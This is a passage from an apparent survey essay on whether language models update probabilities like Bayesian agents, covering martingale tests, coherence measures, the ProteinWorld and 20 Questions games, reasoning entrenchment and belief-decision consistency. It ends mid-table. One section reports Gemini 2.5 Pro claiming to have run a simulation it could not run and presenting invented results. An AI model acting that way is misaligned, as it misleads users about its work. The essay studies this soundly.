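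A model can pass both martingale checks even if the order of the flips affects its predictions. Gupta and colleagues' discounted rule is an example. If the current prediction is *p* and the total weight is *N* = *a* + *b*, the next prediction is (*γNp* + 1)/(*γN* + 1) after heads and *γNp*/(*γN* + 1) after tails. Heads has probability *p*, so the average next prediction is (*γNp* + *p*)/(*γN* + 1) = *p*. The rule therefore satisfies the martingale property for any *γ*, although it gives recent flips more weight. This kind of discounting cannot explain the failures Falck and colleagues found, and their checks would not have detected it.

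Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results justify rejecting the hypothesis they tested, that the models treat the data as exchangeable. A model whose predictions assumed that a coin's bias changes over time could fail their checks and still be Bayesian, but that assumption would be wrong for a clinical trial. The models they tested are also old, and none of them reasons before answering.

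### Averaging over orders

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable. They argue that what matters is how much predictive accuracy a model loses as a result. They measure this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the Bayesian prediction is *b* and the model's is *q*, the model's average extra loss is

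KL(*b*, *q*) = Σ *b*(*y*) × log₂[*b*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes *y*. The unit is the bit, and the extra loss is zero only if the two predictions are equal.

Suppose a model is given three heads and one tail. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the Bayesian probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3, but the model predicts 0.73 if the tail came first and 0.60 if it came last. Each prediction has an expected loss about 0.014 bits higher than the Bayesian one. The average of the two, 0.665, has almost the same expected loss as the Bayesian prediction. Chlon and colleagues prove that the loss from using a single order is always the sum of the averaged prediction's loss and an additional loss from not averaging.

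One experiment tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on sequences of zeros and ones, using a Beta(½, ½) prior as the benchmark. After 256 outcomes, the extra loss relative to the benchmark from a single order was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. Averaging over orders reduced it to 0.002 and 0.001, so order effects seem to account for most of the extra loss.

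Averaging removes the effect of the order of past outcomes from any model's predictions, however bad they are, so the evidence for Bayesian behaviour has to come from how close the averages are to the formula. After 256 outcomes, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same prediction, so Chlon and colleagues also used short sequences to compare the models with a rule that predicts the observed frequency. After four outcomes, the models' averaged predictions were clearly closer to the Bayesian benchmark. But the frequency rule assigns zero probability to an outcome that has not yet occurred, and any method that assigns such outcomes some probability would beat it.

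The evidence that the models track the counts is better. Chlon and colleagues used probes to read the number of ones and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B. When they copied the activations that carried this information from one prompt into another with different counts, the prediction moved about 88 percent of the way to the first prompt's prediction. Copying random parts of the activations had almost no effect. The counts therefore come close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, at least for this task.

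The order effects come from the way a transformer, the type of network behind these models, receives information about position. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers without this information, order made no difference. All four standard ways of supplying it brought the effect back. Resetting the positions in Qwen2.5 7B reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold but made the predictions slightly worse.

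Chlon and colleagues' argument is a good answer for someone who only needs the next prediction, but it is less reassuring for the drug company, which needs a long run of generated patients, because the extra loss accumulates. A loss of 0.02 bits per outcome adds up to 2 bits over 100 outcomes, so the Bayesian gives a typical sequence about four times the probability that the model does. A small loss at each step is therefore compatible with the failures over long continuations. The averages over orders also don't help someone who asks once, in one order. A developer can average over several orders, which requires running the model once for each order, but may gain little. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the example questions raised accuracy only from 69.9 to 70.1 percent, which could be chance.

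Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude from such results that developers should not rely on the language model to update probabilities. They propose a separate control program that keeps probabilities for a few important questions, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and treats the models' messages as evidence. This requires an estimate of how reliable the messages are. They warn that repeated messages may share the same errors, so counting each as independent would make the program overconfident.

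### Predictions that drift as a model answers itself

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions instead of coin flips. They told a model to answer the same question many times in a row, with each answer added to its context. After every answer, they read the probabilities of all the options directly from the model. An answer the model generated itself contains no new information about the world, so on average it should not change those probabilities.

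For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues describe the stable probabilities as the model's true belief, which it cannot access at the start. They reduced the drift by adding a few "seed" answers, collected in separate runs, to the prompt. They also fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match the ones it would make on average several answers later, which reduced the drift on every benchmark for both Llama and OLMo 3 7B.

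The table shows Llama's accuracy on questions about general knowledge (TinyMMLU), school science (AI2-ARC) and common sense (CSQA).

| Method | TinyMMLU (%) | AI2-ARC (%) | CSQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

These figures make it hard to regard the stable probabilities as the model's true belief. Without seed answers, repeated answering produced probabilities far less accurate than the model's direct answers. With seed answers, the probabilities were about as accurate as the direct answers, but not clearly more so.

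The fine-tuned model was better calibrated in some conditions. With five seed answers, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was smaller than for direct answers on all three benchmarks. On CSQA, it fell from 0.107 to 0.067. With one seed answer, the gap was larger than for direct answers on two of the three. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient. A model could satisfy it by repeating its first answer forever. If that answer is A with probability 0.6, then in 60 percent of runs the model's later probability for A is 1, and in the rest it is 0. The average is still 0.6, even though the model has become certain without any evidence.

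### A secret target that changes

In all these experiments, everything the model needs to remember is in its context. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested what happens when the model has to remember a choice that is not in its context. They gave a model ten numbers or ten named things and told it to choose one secretly, then answer yes-or-no questions from a second model that tried to guess the target. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which target the model had chosen, so the original game continued without this question.

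The table shows how often the target changed from one turn to the next.

| Model | Numbers, no reasoning (%) | Numbers, reasoning (%) | Things, no reasoning (%) | Things, reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | – | 22.6 | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.5 | 54.3 | 37.7 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 71.2 | 12.3 | 33.4 |

The target changed at least once in nearly every game, and the guesser often had no way to notice. GPT-4o's answers never contradicted one another, although its target changed in 43 percent of turns with numbers.

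Random sampling does not explain most of these changes, because Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could. They could not set it to zero for some reasoning models, including Claude, so part of the change in those models may be noise.

Even if the model never chose a target and only had probabilities for the ten candidates, those probabilities should follow Bayes' rule. Suppose 34 is the most likely target at the start, and the model answers "yes" when asked whether the number is even. This eliminates the odd numbers and raises the probabilities of all the even ones by the same factor, so 34 should remain the most likely. If the model names 58 on the next turn, it has not conditioned on its answer. Answering "no" would have contradicted the target it was most likely to name.

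Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 14B with a penalty for moving away from its initial distribution over the ten numbers. This reduced the share of turns in which its target changed from 36.8 to 14.0 percent, but its answers still contained contradictions in every game. They then trained the model instead only to give the right reply when asked for its target. This reduced contradictions to 14 percent of games, but the target still changed in 31.6 percent of turns. Both measures are needed because a model can keep its target stable by ignoring what it has told the guesser.

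Filbry and colleagues found that models are much more coherent within one conversation than across several, because their earlier answers remain in the context. A secret choice is not in the context, so the model has to work it out again at every turn. Luo and colleagues report that the target stops shifting when the context states it. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reports a similar test with a hidden word and argues that language agents need a private working memory, where a model can record such a choice without showing it to the other player.

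## Updating on stated evidence

A model can give coherent probabilities at each moment and still revise them badly when evidence arrives. Suppose it says that a missing parcel has a 20 percent chance of being lost rather than delayed. It also says that tracking goes silent for three days for 90 percent of lost parcels and 15 percent of delayed ones. The tracking then goes silent. Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in odds form, in which the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio:

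*P*(*H* given *E*)/*P*(not-*H* given *E*) = [*P*(*H*)/*P*(not-*H*)] × [*P*(*E* given *H*)/*P*(*E* given not-*H*)].

A probability of 0.20 means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.15 = 6, so the new odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 0.60. If the model instead reports 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, its posterior is inconsistent with its own numbers, because it has treated the silence as if the likelihood ratio were 16.

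Now suppose the courier's records show that only 2 percent of missing parcels are lost, but the model's likelihoods for the tracking evidence are correct. The evidence should then raise the odds of loss from 1:49 to 6:49, a probability of 0.11. A model with a 20 percent prior would be coherent if it reported 0.60, even though that is too high given the records. Reporting 0.11 would match the records but be inconsistent with the model's own prior and likelihoods.

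Some experimenters compute the correct posterior independently of the model, usually from a prior and likelihoods they put in the prompt. Others ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods and check its posterior against those. *BASIL* (2025) uses the second method, treating a model's "beliefs" as the probabilities it states and making no assumption about its internal states.

### Nurses who never operate

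Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem about a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated the share of doctors and the share of nurses of that person's sex who perform surgery. Each model completed 420 sessions, each in a single conversation.

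In at least 99 percent of sessions, the models answered that no nurses perform surgery. The likelihood ratio is then infinite, so whoever operated must be the doctor, whatever the prior. Yet both models often put the probability of this below 100 percent. The order of the questions made a large difference. All 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100 percent when it first gave the shares of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, but its median posterior was 95 percent when it gave those shares last. Asking all the questions in one conversation therefore did not guarantee coherence, because Claude could give a posterior before stating the likelihoods that contradicted it.

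The model might have rounded a small number down to zero. Claude's median prior that the man was the doctor was about 0.67, or odds of 2 to 1. A posterior of 95 percent means odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio would have to be 9.5. If the true figure for nurses were just under 0.5 percent, this ratio would require that fewer than 5 percent of male doctors operate, which is implausibly low. For the woman, whose prior odds were 1 to 2, the same calculation gives a limit of 19 percent of female doctors, so rounding could explain some of the shortfall there.

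Vitali and Banaji also had the models rate someone who hears that a man and a woman have both performed surgery and says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. Both models rated this person as unfair and inaccurate. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, since the models had just used base rates in a similar problem about pilots. But if nurses never operate, the man and the woman must both be doctors, and the person who favors the man is wrong. The low accuracy rating fits the numbers the models gave in the hospital problem.

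### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the probabilities that models assign to pieces of text rather than asking models to state numbers. In one example, the text opens with a remark about literature, followed by "My favourite author is" and a name. The evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers."

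The prior is the probability of the name after the opening remark alone. The posterior is its probability when the evidence comes before it, and the likelihood is the probability of the words "social observers" when the name comes first. For two authors *c*₁ and *c*₂ and evidence *x*,

expected update = ln[*P*(*x* given *c*₁)/*P*(*x* given *c*₂)],

observed update = ln[*P*(*c*₁ given *x*)/*P*(*c*₂ given *x*)] − ln[*P*(*c*₁)/*P*(*c*₂)].

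By the odds form of Bayes' rule, the expected and observed updates should be equal. For example, if a model assigns "social observers" four times the probability after Jane Austen as after William Shakespeare, the expected update is ln 4, or 1.39. If the evidence moves the model's odds on Austen only from 1:2 to 1:1, the observed update is ln 2, or 0.69. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across all such comparisons.

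GPT-4o wrote most of the material for the test. The test covered ten categories, each with at least five options, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening remarks, which gave 6,460 comparisons. Imran and colleagues tested models from five families, none of which had been trained for conversation. The table gives results for two models from each family, the smaller first. The slope is the change in the observed update for each unit of expected update, and the last column shows how often the two updates had the same sign.

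| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Same direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4 and 67.9 |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7 and 73.7 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4 and 74.3 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8 and 74.7 |
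| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3 and 75.8 |

The coefficient rose with model size in every family, apart from one reversal between two GPT-2 models. Across all models, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. Models with higher coefficients also scored higher on six benchmarks. The relationship was statistically significant for the four that test difficult reasoning, science, mathematics and general knowledge, but not for the two that test following instructions and reasoning through long stories.

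A correlation shows whether updates are in proportion to the evidence, but not whether they are large enough. A model whose updates were always a tenth of the required size would still have a correlation of 1. The slopes suggest that these models update too little, because a Bayesian's slope would be 1 and all of theirs were below 0.5. If the largest Qwen model's likelihoods favour one author by 16 to 1, a slope of 0.482 means that it updates by only 3.8 to 1. Starting from even odds, it would give that author a probability of 79 percent instead of 94.

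Noise could explain much of this. The probability of a long phrase depends partly on wording unrelated to the author, and errors in the expected updates flatten the fitted line. If a model updated perfectly and all the scatter came from such errors, its slope would equal the square of its coefficient. For the largest Qwen model, that slope would be 0.55, not far above the actual one. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for less probable evidence, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

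The choice of measure even affects whether larger models look more Bayesian. An earlier version of *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, summarised on co-author Riccardo Campanella's website, used the average squared difference between expected and observed updates and found that larger models deviated more. Both results can be true. Suppose a small model makes an update of 0.3 where 1 is required, and a large model makes one of 1.8 where 4 is required. The large model makes a greater share of the required update, 45 percent against 30, but its error is also larger, 2.2 against 0.7. Imran and colleagues dropped the squared error because a model that considered every token equally likely would score perfectly, with expected and observed updates of zero.

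Even a perfect predictor of text might fail the test. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author before the remark about social observers, and the posterior from a text that names the author afterwards. People may use one order more often than the other, or mean something slightly different by each. Bayes' rule requires the probabilities from the two texts to match only if the texts describe the same events.

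### Better answers from worse arithmetic

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having models incorporate evidence into stated probabilities. According to Filbry and colleagues, the experimenters collected a model's own priors and likelihoods for four fixed hypotheses, multiplied them, and measured how far its stated posterior was from the result. Chen and colleagues call this deviation the information processing gap.

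Some ways of updating were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculations. If a model's priors and likelihoods were accurate, no other way of combining them could give better predictions on average. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that the models' probabilities were misspecified, meaning they did not describe the world correctly.

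Suppose, for example, that a model gives a patient a 10 percent chance of pneumonia and says that fever and a cough are each five times as likely with pneumonia as without. If it treats the two symptoms as independent, the odds rise from 1:9 to 25:9, a probability of 0.74. But fever and coughs often occur together in other illnesses, so the pair may be only eight times as likely with pneumonia. The correct odds would then be 8:9, a probability of 0.47. A model that says 0.50 when asked directly would disagree with the 0.74 calculated from its own likelihoods, but it would be much closer to the correct probability.

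Forcing this model to obey Bayes' rule would make its diagnosis worse. It would also have made Claude Haiku's answers worse on the problems in Potash's experiment where those answers conflicted most. When a model's stated posterior differs from the calculated one, the developer still has to find out whether the prior, the likelihoods or the update is wrong.

*BayesBench* found a related gap between inferring a hidden state and using it to make predictions. Across seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were better at inferring the state from evidence that arrived over several turns. Their updates occasionally matched the Bayesian posterior, but this did not reliably improve their predictions.

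### Two games with a Bayesian oracle

When the experimenter knows the odds, misspecified likelihoods can't explain a model's departure from Bayesian updating. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* uses two-player poker, where a program can calculate the chances of an opponent's possible hands. One calculation used only the visible cards, and another also updated on how the opponent had played. Across 1,084 stated beliefs, Llama 3.1 70B was closer to the calculation that ignored the opponent's actions. The difference was only 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to at most 1, so it shows a tendency to neglect this evidence rather than a complete failure to use it.

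Filbry and colleagues, whose tests of coherence within and between conversations are described above, built two games that apply the two standards separately. In each game, the model repeatedly chooses an experiment, receives the result and updates its probabilities. A program they call a Bayesian oracle does the same using Bayes' rule.

The first game is 20 Questions, in which the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. No one can list every animal with a probability, so the model keeps a changing list of candidates. After each answer, it adds new candidates, rates how well each one fits all the answers so far, and drops those that fit badly. The ratings, scaled to add up to 1, serve as its posterior.

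The oracle's likelihoods come from the same model. For each candidate and each question, the experimenters prompted the model to answer as a player with that animal in mind, and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes". Suppose the game has established that the animal swims and is common on farms. The model's probabilities for these answers might be 0.9 and 0.6 for a duck, and 0.1 and 0.9 for a hen. The products are 0.54 and 0.09, so the oracle's odds on the duck are 6 to 1. If the model rates the duck's fit at 0.6 and the hen's at 0.3, its own odds are only 2 to 1, which is inconsistent with the probabilities it gave for the separate answers.

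This oracle can be wrong too, because it treats a model's uncertainty about different questions as independent. Suppose a model assigns a 0.7 chance that a hippopotamus counts as "aquatic" and a 0.7 chance that it counts as "living in water". Both numbers reflect the same uncertainty, so the chance that both descriptions fit is close to 0.7, but the oracle multiplies them to get 0.49. After many overlapping questions, some of the measured disagreement could come from this assumption.

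The second game, ProteinWorld, uses a posterior computed outside the model being tested. Filbry and colleagues generated five artificial worlds, each with eight classes of protein, eight hidden attributes and six possible laboratory experiments. A language model invented the names, so no model could have learned about them in training. The prompt gives the prior and the exact probability distributions that connect proteins, attributes and results. In the simple version, a formula gives the posterior. In the hard version, attributes depend on one another in non-linear ways and the measurements are noisy, so even the oracle has to estimate the posterior by simulation.

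Filbry and colleagues measured disagreement with KL divergence, the extra log loss introduced earlier. It is especially large when a model gives almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still possible under the oracle's posterior. They used the oracle's posterior as the benchmark, rather than the model's, because a scientist who wrongly rules out a hypothesis may never return to it. To avoid infinite values, they raised any probability below one in a million to one in a million.

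### With and without reasoning

Five open models (Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6 35B) played both games without reasoning. All departed substantially from the oracle after only a few experiments, even in the simple version of ProteinWorld.

In one small example with four proteins and equal prior probabilities, an experiment measured an attribute at −1.47. The density of that value was 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase and practically zero for the other two. The odds on Xylocorein should therefore have been 29 to 1, a probability of 0.967. The larger Gemma 4 model assigned 0.643 to Xylocorein and 0.357 to Nebulase, odds of less than 2 to 1. It favored the right protein but gave the evidence far too little weight. The KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the model's is about 0.46 bits. Filbry and colleagues report that newer models often made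 this kind of error, while the older ones did no better than guessing.

The errors affected the outcome of the games. A second oracle chose its own experiments, always picking the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. By the end, every model without reasoning gave the correct answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than this oracle did. Some of the weaker models almost never identified the animal. Part of the gap comes from choosing worse experiments, since a model that has misjudged the evidence so far will also misjudge which experiment would be most informative.

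Reasoning helped all three models that could use it. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their posteriors were nearly exact regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and the larger Gemma matched the oracle's success throughout. In the example above, it calculated each density step by step and reached the correct 0.967. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing. Models also used thousands of tokens rechecking answers that were already right.

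The improvement in 20 Questions was large but less complete. The larger Gemma was mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. This comparison is also harder to interpret, because Filbry and colleagues used the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No" for models without reasoning but asked reasoning models to write a number. Li and colleagues found that these two measures erred in opposite directions for another Qwen model, so some of the apparent gain could come from the change in measure. ProteinWorld doesn't have this problem because every model wrote out its full posterior.

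### Reasoning without new evidence

Reasoning helps in ProteinWorld because the prompt contains everything needed to calculate the answer, which is not true of many questions people ask models. If a model thinks for longer about whether a law will pass, without looking anything up, it may work out what follows from facts it already has, but it gains no outside evidence.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether such reasoning moves a model's opinion in a predictable direction. They fitted the line

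Δ*b* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*b* + error,

where *b* is the model's probability before a step of reasoning and Δ*b* is the change during that step. The Martingale Score is the slope *β*₁. By the martingale property, already familiar from the coin experiments, it should be zero. A positive score means that models that start out more favourable to a claim become more favourable still, relative to those that start out less favourable. With a score of 0.1, for example, starting opinions of 0.8 and 0.2 might move to 0.83 and 0.17. If this happened at every step, the distance between them would grow by 61 percent in five steps.

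The six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, worked on forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. GPT-4o read their reasoning and estimated the probability that each step expressed. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions in which a single model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions.

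Instructing models to think critically hardly helped. The overall average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 with an instruction to stick to their initial view. When two copies of a model debated each other instead, none of the 18 forecasting scores clearly differed from zero.

A model can get a positive score without being stubborn. If its opening estimates are too cautious, so that events it rates at 60 percent happen 80 percent of the time, good reasoning should push those estimates further from 50 percent. That would raise the score and improve the forecasts. But He and colleagues found that setups with scores further from zero tended to have less accurate forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than that from always answering 50 percent, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a slightly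 worse one. This is evidence against cautious opening estimates as the explanation for positive scores, though it is a correlation across setups.

Random errors in GPT-4o's readings are also unlikely to explain the result. If GPT-4o rates an opening opinion too high by chance, the next change will look too low, which pushes the score down. Such errors would therefore make entrenchment look weaker than it is. It would be harder to rule out a consistent pattern in the models' writing, such as cautious openings and firm conclusions regardless of their underlying beliefs.

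He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason, but they tested DeepSeek's V3 and R1. DeepSeek built R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. R1 scored lower than V3 in eight of the nine step-by-step setups. On contested opinions without special instructions, R1 scored 0.050 and V3 scored 0.116. R1's scores were still positive in all nine setups, and one pair of models cannot show that this kind of training generally reduces entrenchment.

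### Simulations that never ran

Reasoning alone was not enough in the hard version of ProteinWorld. Filbry and colleagues gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro, first without tools and then able to write and run Python code. In a small example with four proteins and two experiments, they also tried telling the model not to use simulation. The table shows the model's posteriors.

| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
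|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly, writing that no formula would give the answer and that it should draw many random samples of the hidden attributes and average the likelihoods. It then described running this simulation and reported results, although it had no means of doing so. It gave Somatoplexin a probability of 85 percent, when the true probability was about 26 percent.

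When told not to simulate, Gemini reasoned from the signs of the attributes. One of the experiments had given a result that is more likely when a certain attribute is positive, and this attribute is nearly always negative for Luminase and Somatoplexin. Gemini therefore ruled both out completely, even though the result was still possible for them. A typical Somatoplexin protein would produce it about one time in six.

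The posterior without simulation has a much worse KL divergence than the one with invented results, about 7 bits against 1.5, even though its probabilities are closer to the oracle's on average. The difference comes from the two zeros, and its size depends on the floor of one in a million. With a floor of one in a thousand, the 7 bits would be about 2.8. Average divergences in this experiment are therefore better evidence that a model went badly wrong than of how wrong it was.

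Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its posterior was within 0.014 of the oracle's for all four. Across the full set of games, its divergence from the oracle fell close to zero, and it identified proteins as successfully as the oracle. Without the tool, the model had already chosen the right method but had no way to carry it out.

Not every reasoning model invents results. The larger Gemma 4 recognised that it could not run code and went straight to a rough numerical approximation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, and the experiment does not show how often newer ones would invent results. For a user, an invented simulation is worse than an admitted approximation because the answer looks just like one from a program that ran. The user could tell the difference by checking the record of tool calls.

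### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

Developers have often assumed that language models do not update reliably, and have built programs (scaffolds or harnesses) to do it for them. Papamarkou and colleagues recommended this approach. BED-LLM, by Deepro Choudhury and colleagues, is one such system for 20 Questions. The language model proposes animals and questions, and estimates the probability of a "yes" for one animal and one question at a time. The surrounding program keeps the list of animals, treats those still on it as equally likely, and calculates which question would be most informative.

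Filbry and colleagues rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt instructing a reasoning model to do all of this itself and return only the next question. Three current open models identified animals as often with the single prompt as with BED-LLM, and sometimes more often. BED-LLM had done better in the original tests, which used older models. Filbry and colleagues conclude that such scaffolds may no longer be necessary for modern reasoning models.

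The comparison supports conclusions only about this scaffold and this game. BED-LLM loses information by assuming that all remaining animals are equally likely, and a program that kept graded probabilities might still beat the single prompt. The single prompt also doesn't ask the model to report a posterior. Success at guessing animals doesn't show that the model kept coherent probabilities during the game, because a player can do well by asking questions that split the remaining animals roughly in half.

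A scaffold can also do things that better reasoning does not replace. Filbry and colleagues favour keeping an explicit record of the probabilities, because models' answers often conflict between conversations and people need to be able to inspect what a system currently believes. They would leave the updating to the model and its tools. A laboratory that ran an AI system for months could then see that the system had given one hypothesis a probability of 90 percent in March, and which result had led to that estimate.

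### Whether the agent includes its tools

When Gemini writes a program that computes the posterior, it is not obvious whether Gemini or the program is the Bayesian agent. Savage's axioms do not settle this, since they apply to an agent's choices and not to how it arrives at them. A statistician who uses a computer is no less rational than one who works by hand, and we attribute the conclusion to her because she chose the model, checked the output and acts on it.

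Gemini did some of these things. It worked out how the attributes, proteins and results were related, wrote a correct program and used its output to choose the next experiment. The last step comes close to Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. But without the Python tool, the same network gave Somatoplexin a probability of 0.847 instead of 0.266. If we call 0.266 the model's belief, then its belief given the same evidence depends on whether a developer has switched the tool on.

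It is therefore more accurate to treat the model and its tools together as the agent. A company might test a model with code execution, find that its posteriors are nearly exact, and then use it in a product without code execution, where the test results would not apply. Likewise, a model's failures without tools are weak evidence of how it would update in a laboratory where it can run simulations.

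Even the larger agent is Bayesian only in a limited sense here. ProteinWorld's prompts supply the prior and every likelihood, so the experiment shows that Gemini with code can apply Bayes' rule to probabilities it is given. For an actual protein, the model would have to supply the probabilities itself, and any mistakes in them would carry through to the result even if the program multiplied them correctly. For example, if the model wrote a program that wrongly treated fever and a cough as independent, the program would return 0.74 with no indication of the error.

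## Whether stated beliefs explain decisions

Suppose a model gives a storm a 70 percent chance of hitting a harbour and a 30 percent chance of missing it. In a new conversation with the same forecast, it advises the harbour master to leave the boats where they are. That could be good advice if moving the boats is expensive. But if the model also advises moving them for storms with a 20 percent chance of hitting, no single set of costs explains both answers, so its advice doesn't follow from its stated probabilities, even though those are coherent.

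A model's stated probabilities can be coherent without explaining its decisions, because the laws of probability relate those numbers only to one another. A model produces a forecast and a recommendation in separate runs, and may have learned each from different kinds of text. Medical websites, for example, advise seeing a doctor about symptoms that are almost always harmless.

In Savage's theory, an agent's probabilities are the numbers that, combined with its utilities, reproduce its choices. An experimenter who sees only the choices has to infer both the probabilities and the utilities. If the agent also states its probabilities, the experimenter can test whether any utilities would make its choices consistent with them. This test comes closest to Savage's idea of belief, and it is also a version of Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

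### Diagnoses and probabilities in separate conversations

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on medical diagnosis. They later revised the tests and retitled the paper *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The results below come from the later version.

Two of the four settings use real data. One uses heart recordings from Columbia University Medical Center, labelled for structural heart disease, and the other uses a US health survey that covers diabetes. The other two settings concern fever in children and colic in crying infants. For these, an expert in paediatric medicine built Bayesian networks, which specify how the probability of each symptom or condition depends on others.

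The models were GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each was tested on 200 patients per setting, five times per patient. One prompt described a patient and asked for the probability of the condition. Another, in a separate conversation, gave the same description and asked whether the model could decide, and what it would decide if it had to. The model could therefore diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. Separating the conversations prevented the model from reading its own probability and picking an action to match.

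### Noisy choices and unknown utilities

No one knows in advance how a model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, and its decision may vary between samples. The random utility model, a standard tool in economics, allows for both. It assumes that the agent chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*θ*) × *u*(*a*, *θ*) + *ε*ₐ,

where the sum runs over the possible states *θ*, here ill and healthy. The utility function *u* can be anything, and *ε*ₐ is a random disturbance to the appeal of each action. The disturbance must be unrelated to the patient's details, the true state and the agent's belief.

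For example, suppose a missed illness carries a loss of 4 and a false alarm a loss of 1. If the probability of illness is 0.3, diagnosing illness has an expected loss of 0.7 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 1.2. Without noise, the agent would always diagnose illness. Under the exponential formula that Helzner used, with a sensitivity of 1, it does so 62 percent of the time.

The later version covers a broader class of agents, with random utility as a special case. These agents choose how often to take each action by weighing expected utility against a penalty that depends only on those frequencies.

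### A hundred patients at 0.3

In this framework, whatever the agent knows about a patient's condition affects its choice only through its belief. Among patients it gives the same probability of illness, the true condition should therefore not help predict its action. The table below uses invented data for two models that each gave the same 100 patients a 0.3 probability of illness, when 30 of them were ill.

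| Model | True condition | Diagnosed ill | Diagnosed healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ill (30) | 18 | 12 |
| A | Healthy (70) | 42 | 28 |
| B | Ill (30) | 27 | 3 |
| B | Healthy (70) | 33 | 37 |

Model A diagnoses 60 percent of the ill patients and 60 percent of the healthy ones as ill, as an agent with noisy choices and a belief of 0.3 might do. Model B also diagnoses 60 patients as ill, but they include 90 percent of the ill patients and only 47 percent of the healthy ones. Its decisions must draw on information that is not reflected in its stated belief of 0.3. Both models are perfectly calibrated on these patients, so a calibration test would not distinguish them.

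Yamin and colleagues measured the size of such failures by predicting each patient's condition twice, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action. For Model B, adding the action would reduce the average squared error from 0.21 to 0.176, or 16 percent. For Model A, it would make no difference. The table shows the actual percentage reductions with 95 percent intervals.

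| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
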